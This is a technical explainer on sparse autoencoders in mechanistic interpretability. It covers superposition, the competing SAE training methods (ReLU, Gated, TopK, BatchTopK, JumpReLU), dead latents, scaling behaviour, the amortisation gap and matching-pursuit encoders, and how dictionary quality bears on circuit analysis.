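# Dictionary quality and circuit interpretability in sparse autoencoders

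## What are sparse dictionaries and circuits, and what does dictionary quality mean?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one. It rewrites each internal state of the larger network as a sum of a few entries from a long learned list, called the dictionary. Each entry has a direction in the space of internal states and, ideally, a meaning that a person can name, such as "text in Arabic script". Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks, use these entries to build circuits, which are causal accounts of how a network produces a particular output.

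The same network yields different dictionaries depending on the training method, sparsity setting, dictionary size and random initialization. A circuit inherits the faults of the dictionary it is built from, so dictionary quality matters. Quality is hard to judge partly because "good" has at least three meanings here, and a dictionary can be good in one sense and poor in the others.

### Activations, neurons and superposition

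A transformer, the usual kind of language model, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries a vector of numbers for each token through a stack of layers. That running vector is the residual stream. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, writes the work of one layer, in simplified form, as

$$r_{\ell+1}(t) = r_\ell(t) + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(r_\ell)_t + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(r_\ell(t)),$$

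where $r_\ell(t)$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and token $t$. The attention part moves information between tokens. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each token separately: it multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to every coordinate of the result, and multiplies by a second matrix. Both parts add their output to the stream, where later layers can pick it up. An activation is the vector of values at any one of these places, and the coordinates inside the MLP are its neurons.

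Many neurons have no single meaning, even though they look like the natural parts to study. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

The best-known explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network can represent more features than it has dimensions, with one direction per feature and some overlap between the directions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) set it out in *Toy Models of Superposition*. A feature here is a property that the model itself represents, for instance that the text is in French. The term is hard to define more precisely. Elhage and colleagues considered "any function of the input" and "any property a human can understand", found fault with both, and used properties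 to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, a definition they admitted is slightly circular.

There is plenty of room for such a scheme because, although a space of $n$ dimensions holds only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with $n$. The drawback is interference, which means that reading off one feature also picks up a little of every other feature whose direction overlaps with it.

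*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a small example to show why sparsity makes interference between features tolerable. Three features lie in a plane along unit vectors $u_1, u_2, u_3$ at 120° to one another, so any two have inner product $-\tfrac12$. If only the first feature is present, with strength $t > 0$, the activation is $h = t\,u_1$, and its inner products with the three directions are $t$, $-t/2$ and $-t/2$. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, removes the two false readings and leaves exactly $(t, 0, 0)$, so two dimensions can represent three features without loss when only one is present.

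The scheme fails when features occur together. If the first two are present at strength $t$, the readings are $t/2$, $t/2$ and $-t$, so both features come out at half their true value. If all three are present at equal strength, the vectors cancel, and no decoder can distinguish the result from an activation with no features. The scheme is still useful when features are rare, because they seldom occur together. If each feature occurs independently on 1% of inputs, only about one in a hundred of the inputs that contain any feature contains more than one.

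Elhage and colleagues showed that networks can learn such codes through training alone. They trained small networks to compress synthetic features into fewer dimensions than there were features, then recover them. Given five features and two dimensions, a network trained on features that were always present kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four features in opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon. They thought it "very unclear" what to generalise from this to real networks.

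A neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. Shi and colleagues give the example of two features that lie along two perpendicular neuron axes. If both features are rotated together by 45°, each neuron responds to both, although the features are still perpendicular to each other. Bricken and colleagues tried to train models without superposition, but they found polysemantic neurons even when only one neuron was active at a time. This happened because a neuron that covers two features ambiguously can reduce the prediction error more than a neuron that covers one cleanly. The team abandoned the attempt and looked for a way to recover the feature directions after training.

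### From image patches to language models

Sparse dictionary learning is the problem of recovering unknown directions from vectors that are sparse sums of them. In 1996, Olshausen and Field's *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* applied it to photographs of natural scenes. The paper described each patch of 16 by 16 pixels as a weighted sum of 192 learned patterns, and minimised the squared error plus a penalty that rises when many weights are in use at once. The learned patterns were small, localised and oriented, much like those that cells in the primary visual cortex respond to. The method also recovered the known components of artificial images, even when they overlapped.

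Their procedure solved a fresh optimisation problem for every image. An SAE replaces that with a single pass through an encoder. For an activation $h$ with $d$ coordinates and a dictionary of $m$ entries, usually many times more than $d$, it computes

$$z = \sigma(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,h + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{dec}}.$$

In the basic version $\sigma$ is a ReLU. The vector $z$ holds one non-negative number per dictionary entry, most of them zero, and $\hat h$ is the reconstruction. Column $j$ of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is the decoder direction of entry $j$, the vector that this entry adds to the reconstruction when it is active. Training minimises the average of

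$$\mathcal L = \|h - \hat h\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

over a large sample of activations, where $\|z\|_1$ is the sum of the entries of $z$ and $\lambda$ sets how much reconstruction error a gain in sparsity is worth.

Penalising the sum of the entries can produce exact zeros, as the case of a single entry $z$ shows. If the activation is $a$ times a decoder direction of length one, the loss is $(a - z)^2 + \lambda z$. Its minimum over $z \ge 0$ is at $z = a - \lambda/2$ if $a$ exceeds $\lambda/2$, and at zero otherwise. The penalty therefore sets weak entries to zero and reduces every strong one by $\lambda/2$, an underestimate that later training methods try to remove. The decoder directions also need a fixed length, since otherwise training could halve $z$, double the directions, and lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

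The encoder is deliberately weak. It is a linear map followed by a ReLU, which resembles what a layer of the model can compute. Bricken and colleagues worried that older iterative solvers might find features that the model itself can't access. The simpler encoder also scales to billions of examples.

The early papers called the learned entries "features". More recent work, including *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), often uses "latents" instead. It is useful to distinguish latents, which are units of the dictionary, from features, which are in the model. The loss above does not refer to the model's features, so any claim that a latent corresponds to one needs separate evidence.

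Two groups brought the method to language models in the autumn of 2023. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, worked mainly on the residual streams of two small models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. To score a latent, they had a language model describe the text that activates it, then predict its activity on other text from the description alone. Latents scored well above neurons, random directions and principal components, but the advantage shrank in later layers and nearly disappeared by the last. They also ran a causal test on sentences in which the model must name the person who receives something. Editing a few latents shifted the model's prediction towards a different name, and the same shift took more edits with principal components.

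Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activations from a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. One latent they examined closely responds to Arabic script. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens, but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. The neuron whose activity correlates best with the latent responds to a mixture of languages. When the researchers set the latent to zero, the model's predictions of Arabic text got worse. This is good evidence that the latent has a causal role, because the dictionary was trained without any information about effects on the output. However, they chose this latent partly because it was easy to check. They also looked for a single number they could use to judge whether the autoencoder as a whole was working, but reported finding nothing satisfactory.

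### The usual measurements

In practice, researchers report several numbers. L0 is the average number of latents active on a token. Explained variance compares the reconstruction error with the error of always guessing the mean activation:

$$\mathrm{EV} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb E\,\|h - \hat h\|_2^2}{\mathbb E\,\|h - \mathbb E[h]\|_2^2}.$$

An explained variance of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means reconstruction no better than predicting the mean. A dictionary that can use more latents per token (a higher L0) can normally reconstruct more, so explained variance is not very informative when compared across different L0 values.

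For comparing latents with one another, or with a known feature, the standard measure is the cosine similarity of their directions,

$$\cos(d_i, d_j) = \frac{\langle d_i, d_j\rangle}{\|d_i\|\,\|d_j\|},$$

which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. In a space of several hundred dimensions two random directions almost always score close to 0, so a similarity of 0.8 is far beyond chance. It still concerns direction only, and leaves open whether the two latents are active on the same text.

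### Circuits

Zhao defines a circuit as a small directed subgraph of a model's internal variables whose values suffice, under specified interventions, to reproduce a chosen behaviour. A circuit differs from a diagram because anyone who proposes one must be able to predict what happens when they delete a node or replace its value with the value from another input. The nodes may be neurons or attention heads, but latents are attractive because they could provide nodes with readable labels.

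### Three meanings of quality

In the simplest sense, a dictionary is good if it reconstructs activations well at a given L0. Measuring this takes little compute, and training optimizes it directly.

In a stricter sense, dictionary quality means that the latents match the model's features, both in direction and in when they are active. A latent can match a feature's direction but fail to activate when the feature is present. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Bal (2026) with known artificial features, 22 of which matched a latent's decoder direction with a cosine similarity above 0.90. In a well-trained dictionary, 2 of the 22 matching latents never activated when their feature was present, compared with up to 17 in a deliberately degraded dictionary.

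For someone who wants to explain a model's behaviour, dictionary quality means that circuits built from the dictionary are short, readable and accurate, in the sense that interventions on the model have the effects the circuit predicts. These goals conflict, because the easiest way to make a circuit short and readable is to leave out parts of the computation.

Good reconstruction does not guarantee that latents match features. Two extreme dictionaries reconstruct activations perfectly without finding any features. The first has two latents for every coordinate of the activation, one for its positive values and one for its negative values. It only reproduces the neurons, and a sparsity penalty rules it out. The second, a limit that *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* mentions, has a separate latent for every activation in the data. It only copies the data, but a sparsity penalty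 does not rule it out because its L0 is 1. Real dictionaries lie somewhere between these extremes, and whether the sparsest good reconstruction there matches the model's own features is an empirical question.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether dictionaries that explain much of the variance also recover the true features, using synthetic data in which those features were known. The features were 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, and each activation was a sum of about 20 of them. The dictionaries had 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20. In one version, some features occurred in roughly one sample in 16 and others in one in 300,000, to imitate the uneven frequencies in real data. Dictionaries from all four training methods explained about 71% of the variance, but three methods recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, nearly all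 of them frequent ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. When all features were equally frequent, the fourth method recovered 99.9% of them, while one of the others recovered only 3 of the 3,200 and still explained 67% of the variance. These percentages do not carry over to language models, whose features are presumably correlated and hierarchical, but the experiment does show that a dictionary can explain most of the variance while recovering almost none of the features.

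Good reconstruction does not guarantee good circuits either, but for a different reason. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes squared error as allocating a dictionary's capacity by distance in activation space. The model's later layers may weigh directions differently. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses explained variance as a secondary measure and similarly cautions that it does not capture the downstream effects of reconstruction errors.

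The variance a component carries can be a poor guide to its effect on a model's behaviour. Shi and colleagues report a case from Braun and colleagues in which the direction with the highest variance at one place in a model had no effect on behaviour after the first token. An ordinary dictionary used 593 latents to represent that direction, while a dictionary trained on the model's output used 2. They also describe work by Gurnee and colleagues (2026), who isolated a component carrying a median of 6 to 7% of the variance in a set of concept vectors. Swapping that component between two concepts brought the second concept into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when everything else was swapped. This result comes from proprietary models, and Shi and colleagues found no replication, so it deserves some caution. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* describes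 a cruder test that supports the same conclusion. When researchers ran GPT-4 on the reconstructions of a dictionary with 16 million latents, its predictions fell to the level of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

The part of the activations that a dictionary fails to reconstruct still affects the model's later layers. Researchers can include this part in the circuit as an error node, which has no readable content, or leave it out and describe a somewhat different model. Even a dictionary that matched every feature would not be enough to explain a circuit, because latents describe activations, and researchers would still have to work out what the model's weights do with them.

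## How do the training method and the optimiser shape a dictionary?

Most methods for training SAEs minimise the same squared reconstruction error but differ in how they keep the number of active latents low. Researchers introduced each newer method to fix a particular defect of an older one. The method alone doesn't determine the result, because training can leave most of a dictionary unused, and an encoder can pick poor combinations of latents even when the latents' directions are right.

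### The L1 penalty and shrinkage

The basic SAE computes its latents as $z = \mathrm{ReLU}(\pi)$, where the pre-activations $\pi = W_{\mathrm{enc}}h + b_{\mathrm{enc}}$ are the scores that the encoder gives each latent. Training penalises the sum of the latents' values, $\lambda\sum_i z_i$, which is known as the L1 penalty. Gradient descent can't minimise the number of active latents directly, because that number changes in jumps and its gradient is zero almost everywhere.

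The sum depends on both the number of active latents and their strength. In the single-latent case worked out earlier, a latent of true strength $a$ settles at $a-\lambda/2$. With $a=1$ and $\lambda=0.2$, the latent takes the value 0.9, although a value of 1 would reconstruct the activation perfectly. This underestimate, known as shrinkage, does not increase sparsity, because the latent is active either way.

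In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) measured shrinkage in trained dictionaries by finding how much they had to rescale the reconstructions to minimise the error. Reconstructions from ReLU dictionaries were too small, and the bias grew with $\lambda$.

Early recipes fixed every decoder direction at length one, because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by lengthening the directions. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) instead describes leaving the lengths free and penalising $\lambda\sum_i z_i\|d_i\|$, where $d_i$ is the decoder direction of latent $i$. The team believed this was the most important change it had made to its recipe since *Towards Monosemanticity*.

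### Gated encoders

A ReLU encoder has another weakness. A latent's pre-activation is often slightly positive when its feature is absent. Lowering the bias removes these false positives, but it takes the same amount off every true activation. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues therefore gave the encoder two parts, one to decide whether a latent is active and one to estimate its value:

$$z = \mathbf 1[\pi_{\mathrm{gate}} > 0]\odot \mathrm{ReLU}(\pi_{\mathrm{mag}}).$$

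Here $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Both parts read the activation along the same directions, and differ only in a scale and a bias per latent, so the encoder gains few parameters. The loss is

$$\mathcal L = \|h-\hat h\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\|\mathrm{ReLU}(\pi_{\mathrm{gate}})\|_1 + \|h-\hat h_{\mathrm{frozen}}(\mathrm{ReLU}(\pi_{\mathrm{gate}}))\|_2^2 .$$

The penalty now applies only to the gate. The on-off step passes no gradient back to the gate, so the last term trains the gate to produce values from which a frozen copy of the decoder can reconstruct the activation. The copy is frozen so that these values, which the penalty shrinks, don't alter the dictionary's directions.

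On models of up to 7 billion parameters, Gated dictionaries typically needed about half as many active latents as ReLU dictionaries to preserve the model's predictions equally well. To test whether this advantage came from removing shrinkage, Rajamanoharan and colleagues froze a trained ReLU dictionary and learned only a new scale and shift for each latent. This removed the shrinkage but left most of the gap to the Gated dictionary. The L1 penalty had evidently also led to worse directions during training, which rescaling cannot correct.

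### TopK and BatchTopK

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, dropped the penalty altogether. Their encoder keeps the $k$ largest pre-activations and sets the rest to zero:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(h-b_{\mathrm{pre}})), \qquad \mathcal L = \|h-\hat h\|_2^2 ,$$

where $b_{\mathrm{pre}}$ is a learned offset that the decoder adds back. The researcher chooses L0 directly, with no coefficient to tune. To test for shrinkage, the team held the set of active latents fixed and re-optimised their values. In ReLU dictionaries the values rose on average, while in TopK dictionaries they showed no consistent direction. Even after this correction ReLU dictionaries reconstructed less well, in agreement with the rescaling test on Gated dictionaries.

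Some of the ReLU method's disadvantage may come from weakly active latents that raise L0 but contribute little. Gao and colleagues found that training a ReLU dictionary with a low penalty and then applying TopK sometimes worked better than training with a penalty high enough to reach the same L0.

TopK's own defect is that it gives every token exactly $k$ latents, however much there is to describe. Training also fits the dictionary closely to that value of $k$. When Gao and colleagues let a trained dictionary use many more than $k$ latents per token, its reconstructions got substantially worse. Adding a second loss term computed with $4k$ latents solved this, but made reconstructions at $k$ slightly less accurate.

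Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, moved the limit from the token to the batch. For a batch of $n$ activations, BatchTopK keeps the $nk$ largest values across all of them:

$$Z = \mathrm{BatchTopK}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}H + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \#\{(i,j): Z_{ij}>0\} \le nk ,$$

where the columns of $H$ are the activations. Some activations used a single latent and others more than 80. Many of those with very few came from the marker that opens each text, which carries little information. A latent's activity should not depend on which other texts happen to share its batch, so after training the method switches to a fixed threshold, the average over many batches of the smallest value that survived.

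### JumpReLU and its gradient

A JumpReLU encoder learns a separate threshold $\theta_i$ for each latent:

$$z_i = \pi_i\,H(\pi_i-\theta_i), \qquad \mathcal L = \|h-\hat h\|_2^2+\lambda\|z\|_0 .$$

$H$ is the step function, which is 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones, and $\|z\|_0$ is the number of active latents. In the single-latent example, keeping the latent at its true value adds $\lambda$ to the loss and dropping it adds $a^2$, so the best threshold is $\sqrt\lambda$. With $\lambda=0.2$, the threshold is about 0.45, and an activation of strength 1 keeps the value 1.

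This loss has the zero gradient that made people turn to L1 in the first place. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, got around it by noticing that the loss averaged over all activations does vary smoothly with the threshold, even though the loss on any single activation moves in steps. Its derivative is

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb E[\mathcal L]}{\partial\theta_i} = \big(\mathbb E[I_i\mid \pi_i=\theta_i]-\lambda\big)\,p_i(\theta_i), \qquad I_i = 2\theta_i\,\langle d_i,\,h-\hat h\rangle .$$

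$I_i$ is the amount by which latent $i$ reduces the squared error when it is active right at its threshold, and $p_i(\theta_i)$ is the density of pre-activations there. Gradient descent raises the threshold if this reduction is less than $\lambda$ and lowers it if the reduction is greater.

To estimate this derivative from a batch, the method averages $I_i-\lambda$ over the pre-activations that land in a narrow window around the threshold, and divides by the window's width $\varepsilon$. In code, this amounts to leaving the step function alone in the forward pass and substituting a made-up derivative in the backward pass,

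$$\frac{\partial H(\pi_i-\theta_i)}{\partial\theta_i} \;\to\; -\frac1\varepsilon K\!\left(\frac{\pi_i-\theta_i}{\varepsilon}\right),$$

where $K$ is 1 between $-\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac12$ and 0 elsewhere. Programmers call this a straight-through estimator. A window that is too narrow catches few examples and gives noisy estimates, while a wide one gives biased estimates. The team settled on 0.001 after scaling the activations to a standard size. Encoder and decoder weights get no signal from the L0 penalty, and learn from reconstruction alone.

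### How fair were the comparisons?

Each of these papers reports that its own method matches or beats the earlier ones, but the terms of comparison varied.

| Comparison | Width | L0 | Training budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated with ReLU (Rajamanoharan and colleagues) | ReLU dictionaries 50% wider | Curves over a range | Equal compute |
| TopK with ReLU and Gated (Gao and colleagues) | Equal | Interpolated to match | Unequal: on GPT-2, 8 passes through 6.4 billion tokens for ReLU, 6 for Gated |
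| JumpReLU with TopK and Gated (Rajamanoharan and colleagues) | Equal (131,000) | Curves over a range | 8 billion tokens each; a Gated step costs more |
| BatchTopK with TopK and JumpReLU (Bussmann and colleagues) | Equal | Exact for TopK, tuned for JumpReLU | 1 billion tokens each |

All the comparisons with ReLU favour the newer methods, and the equal-compute test of Gated dictionaries is especially persuasive because it gave ReLU a wider dictionary. The differences among the newer methods are small. On the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, JumpReLU beat Gated and matched or slightly beat TopK. BatchTopK reconstructed activations better than JumpReLU on both GPT-2 Small and the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, but on Gemma it preserved the model's predictions better only at the lowest L0 tested, 16. The JumpReLU dictionaries in that test were trained on an eighth as many tokens as in the original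 JumpReLU experiments, so longer training could change the ranking.

Bussmann and colleagues object that the JumpReLU evaluation compared dictionaries with quite different L0. The objection applies to the human ratings of latents, for which the JumpReLU team picked the dictionaries closest to an L0 of 20, 75 or 150. It applies less to the reconstruction results, which compare whole curves. The raters found latents from all three methods about equally interpretable. The synthetic test by Korznikov and colleagues showed that reconstruction is not a safe way to choose between methods either.

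### Why latents die

A latent that is inactive on an input doesn't affect the reconstruction, so its encoder weights and decoder direction get no gradient from that input. If the latent is inactive on every input, reconstruction training can't reactivate it. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead when it has not been active for 10 million tokens. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of their latents died. They also cite another team's dictionary, in which only 12 million of 34 million latents were alive.

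Their main remedy is an auxiliary loss. At each step it takes the error left by the live latents, $e=h-\hat h$, and asks the 512 dead latents with the highest scores to reconstruct it:

$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{aux}} = \|e-\hat e\|_2^2, \qquad \mathcal L_{\mathrm{total}} = \mathcal L+\tfrac1{32}\mathcal L_{\mathrm{aux}} .$$

Dead latents therefore get a gradient towards whatever the rest of the dictionary fails to reconstruct, which takes about 10% more compute. The team also initialised each latent's encoder weights parallel to its decoder direction, so that every latent at first adds the direction it detects. With both measures, 7% of the latents in a dictionary of 16 million were dead.

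An older remedy for dead latents is resampling, which re-initialises them at intervals. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a version that resets a dead latent from the worst-reconstructed activation in the current batch. Anthropic had stopped resampling by April 2024, because fewer than 1% of its latents were dead by the end of training. It initialised the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, raised the sparsity penalty from zero over the first 5% of training, and lowered the learning rate to zero over the last 20%. JumpReLU dictionaries had few dead latents without any auxiliary loss.

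However, dead latents are rare only in some settings. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark built on artificial features, found that dead latents increased at an L0 of 15 in BatchTopK dictionaries despite the auxiliary loss. The increase was larger with Matryoshka training, in which nested parts of the dictionary must each reconstruct the activation. Most of these latents did activate occasionally, but rarely enough to be counted as dead. *SynthSAEBench* suggests that training may have settled into poor local minima, which are solutions that no small change improves. Latents that activate so rarely take up space in the dictionary and are of little use in tracing circuits.

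### Learning rate, tokens and width

Wider dictionaries need smaller learning rates and more data. Gao and colleagues found that the largest learning rate at which training converged fell as $1/\sqrt m$, where $m$ is the number of latents. The number of tokens needed to converge grew roughly as $m^{0.6}$ for GPT-2 Small and $m^{0.65}$ for GPT-4. If compute per token is proportional to width, doubling the width of a GPT-4 dictionary multiplies the compute needed to reach convergence by about $2^{1.65}$, or 3.1.

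Someone with a fixed compute budget has to divide it between more latents and more training steps. Anthropic's team treated this as an ordinary scaling-law problem. Compute is proportional to the number of latents times the number of steps, so the team trained dictionaries on a four-layer transformer with many combinations of the two and looked for the lowest loss at each budget. The loss was the squared error plus five times the L1 penalty.

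Gao and colleagues doubt that dictionary training should aim for the lowest loss that a given amount of compute can reach. That target suits a language model, because its users want its predictions. Users of a dictionary want the latents, and a wider dictionary reaches a low error more easily whether or not its latents are any good. Gao and colleagues suggest training past the compute-optimal point but stopping short of full convergence. Two dictionaries trained with the same compute can also have similar losses but quite different sparsity. Anthropic reports that training twice as long with half as many latents changed the squared error and the L1 penalty by less than 1% but cut L0 by 30%.

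For fully trained dictionaries on GPT-4, Gao and colleagues fitted the normalised squared error as a function of width and $k$:

$$L(m,k) = e^{-0.50+0.26\ln k-0.017\ln m-0.042\ln k\,\ln m}+e^{-1.32-0.085\ln k}.$$

The first term shrinks as the dictionary widens. Each doubling of the width cuts it by about 11% at $k=32$ and about 14% at $k=128$. The second term does not depend on width. At $k=32$ it is about 0.20, which implies that a fifth of the variance would stay unexplained however wide the dictionary. This describes the range of widths the team could train, but it can't hold without limit, since a dictionary with one latent per activation would reconstruct everything. The team suggests that the activations may contain other kinds of structure, or noise, that sparse sums capture poorly. Larger language models needed more latents to reach the same error at a given $k$.

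Researchers have studied the optimiser itself less. Most groups use Adam, which adapts the step size for each parameter. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) reports that a newer optimiser, Muon, sometimes converged up to five times faster. The paper's autoencoders differ in design from ordinary SAEs, so the speed-up may not carry over.

### What Gemma Scope cost

Many later studies use the dictionaries that Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) released for Google's Gemma 2 models in *Gemma Scope*. The main release has more than 400 JumpReLU dictionaries with over 30 million latents in total. They cover the attention output, MLP output and residual stream at every layer of the 2- and 9-billion-parameter models, and at a few layers of the 27-billion-parameter model. There are over 2,000 dictionaries if versions at different L0 are counted separately.

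The training method was the same throughout. It used Adam with a learning rate of $7\times10^{-5}$, warmed up over 1,000 steps, and batches of 4,096 activations. The sparsity coefficient rose from zero over the first 10,000 steps. Each encoder started as the transpose of its decoder, and the decoder directions stayed at unit length.

Lieberum and colleagues used more than 20% of the compute that went into training GPT-3 and stored about 20 pebibytes of activations. They estimate that storing activations on disk for 10 to 100 days costs at least ten times less than rerunning the language model once to regenerate them.

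Dictionaries with 16,000 latents were trained on 4 billion tokens, those with a million on 16 billion, and those in between on 8 billion. The widest dictionaries therefore have 64 times as many latents as the narrowest but were trained on only four times as many tokens. If the tokens needed grow with width at the rate Gao and colleagues measured, the widest would need at least twelve times as many. That rate comes from TopK dictionaries on other models, and 4 billion tokens may have been more than the small dictionaries needed. Still, the widest dictionaries could be further from convergence than the narrowest, and a comparison across the suite's widths may partly reflect that difference.

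A dictionary's location in the model also matters. Explained variance was roughly comparable for the residual stream, attention outputs and MLP outputs, but replacing the residual stream with its reconstruction harmed the model's predictions more than replacing either of the other two. Lieberum and colleagues conjecture that this is because the residual stream carries everything that earlier layers pass to later ones, while a single layer's output is a small part of it.

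### The amortisation gap

Given a fixed dictionary, finding the best sparse code for an activation is an optimisation problem, and an SAE's single-pass encoder only approximates the solution. Statisticians call this amortised inference, and the amortisation gap is what it costs:

$$\mathbb E_h\big[\ell(h, z_{\mathrm{enc}}(h)) - \min_{z\ge0}\ell(h,z)\big], \qquad \ell(h,z)=\|h-W_{\mathrm{dec}}z-b_{\mathrm{dec}}\|_2^2+\lambda\|z\|_1 .$$

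*The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) points out that the amortisation gap closes only if the encoder is both expressive enough and trained well enough. More training cannot make an encoder more expressive. In *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) proved that an encoder consisting of a linear map and a simple nonlinearity always has a gap when there are more features than dimensions and two or more features can occur together. This holds even under conditions where a sparse solver would recover every code.

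The three unit vectors at 120° from the earlier example show why. Suppose a ReLU encoder could always recover the right code when one or two of the features are present. Let $w$ be the encoder weights of the first latent. This latent must output $t$ for the activation $t\,u_1$ at every strength $t$, so $\langle w,u_1\rangle=1$ and the bias is zero. It must also output $t$ for $t(u_1+u_2)$, so $\langle w,u_2\rangle=0$, and by the same argument $\langle w,u_3\rangle=0$. The three inner products add up to 1. But $u_1+u_2+u_3=0$, so they must add up to 0. No such encoder exists, although a solver that looks for the sparsest non-negative code always finds the right one.

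Shi and colleagues note that for a single linear readout to recover every combination of active features, the number of dimensions must grow almost quadratically with the number of features active at once. Sparse optimisation can recover them with a number of dimensions that grows linearly, up to a logarithmic factor.

The theorem covers all possible sparse combinations, and real activations may rarely include the difficult ones, so it cannot be used to work out the size of the gap in practice. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, measured the gap on artificial activations with 768 dimensions, 3,072 features and about 60 features present at a time. They trained SAEs, kept the decoders, and replaced the encoders' codes with codes optimised for each activation separately. For a TopK dictionary, the correlation with the true feature strengths rose from 0.86 to 0.95 and explained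 variance from 0.81 to 0.92, with L0 unchanged. For a ReLU dictionary, the correlation rose from 0.83 to 0.98. With 12,288 features, however, TopK training learned hardly any of the right directions, and the correlation was 0.02 both before and after the codes were optimised.

A better code isn't necessarily a better description of the model, which is why Bricken and colleagues kept their encoder weak. O'Neill's team found some evidence against this worry. On GPT-2 activations, encoders with an extra layer produced latents that scored as more interpretable, though the model may not use a latent even if it is interpretable.

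### Matching pursuit

Matching pursuit, an algorithm that Mallat and Zhang published in 1993, builds a code one latent at a time. It starts with every latent at zero and a residual $r_0=h-b_{\mathrm{dec}}$. At each step it finds the decoder direction with the largest inner product with the residual, adds that inner product to the latent's value, and subtracts the corresponding vector:

$$j=\arg\max_i\langle d_i,r_t\rangle,\qquad z_j\leftarrow z_j+\langle d_j,r_t\rangle,\qquad r_{t+1}=r_t-\langle d_j,r_t\rangle\,d_j .$$

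If the directions have length one, the new residual is perpendicular to $d_j$, and its squared length has fallen by exactly $\langle d_j,r_t\rangle^2$.

In the 120° example, the activation $u_1+u_2$ has the true code $(1,1,0)$. A single pass, as before, assigns both features a value of $\tfrac12$, which leaves a squared error of 0.25. Matching pursuit first assigns $u_1$ the value $\tfrac12$. The residual has an inner product of $\tfrac34$ with $u_2$, which becomes the second latent's value. The third step returns to $u_1$ and adds $\tfrac38$ to its value. Over these three steps, the squared error falls from 1 to 0.75, 0.19 and then 0.05, and the code approaches the true one.

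To capture hierarchies, *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) used a fixed number of these steps as the encoder of an SAE, called MP-SAE, and trained the dictionary through it. Once the encoder has subtracted a general feature, later steps work only on what that feature left unexplained, so they can pick out the details that distinguish one case from another. Each residual is guaranteed to be perpendicular only to the direction chosen last, but in practice it was often nearly perpendicular to all the earlier ones. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that the error keeps falling as the encoder takes more steps, whereas a ReLU dictionary stops improving once it has used all the latents with positive scores.

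The steps must run one after another, so the method is slower than a single pass. Its greedy choices can also be wrong, and it has done poorly at recovering true features in some synthetic tests. On real activations, Choi and colleagues tested how well the single best latent in each dictionary could detect a labelled concept. On two small language models, MP-SAE scored 0.67, where 0.5 is chance, while the other SAEs scored between 0.70 and 0.75. On images, it was among the best.

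### Changes proposed in 2026

Choi and colleagues' method, ConSDL, trains the dictionary without an encoder, rather than replacing the encoder after training. For every activation, it solves the L1 problem iteratively, refits the values of the chosen latents without the L1 penalty, and then updates the dictionary. A further term penalises similarity between the directions of latents that are active together.

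Their ablation on Pythia-160M, a small language model, shows how much shrinkage can harm a dictionary during training. With sparse coding alone, 9,767 of 12,288 latents died, and the dictionary explained 69% of the variance. Refitting the values eliminated the dead latents and raised the explained variance to 92%, but left 3,191 near-duplicates, which the similarity term removed. At equal width and similar L0, the full method gave more repeatable dictionaries than six kinds of SAE, although its latents detected labelled concepts only about as well as theirs. The method takes more compute to train, and the team did not test it on models with billions of parameters.

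Naihin and Stambler (2026), in *Size Doesn't Matter*, kept the encoder and changed the score. An ordinary pre-activation is an inner product, so it grows with the length of the activation as well as with its alignment to the latent. Most recent transformers rescale the residual stream to a standard length before each layer reads it, which means that the SAE responds to a quantity the layers largely ignore. Swapping directions between pairs of tokens changed the model's predictions 219 times as much as swapping lengths. The new score is

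$$s_i = e^{b}\,\|h_c\|^{a}\cos(h_c,w_i)+b_{\mathrm{enc},i}, \qquad h_c=h-b_{\mathrm{dec}},$$

in which training chooses $a$. A value of 1 gives back the inner product up to a constant, and 0 gives pure cosine similarity. Training settled at about 0.26.

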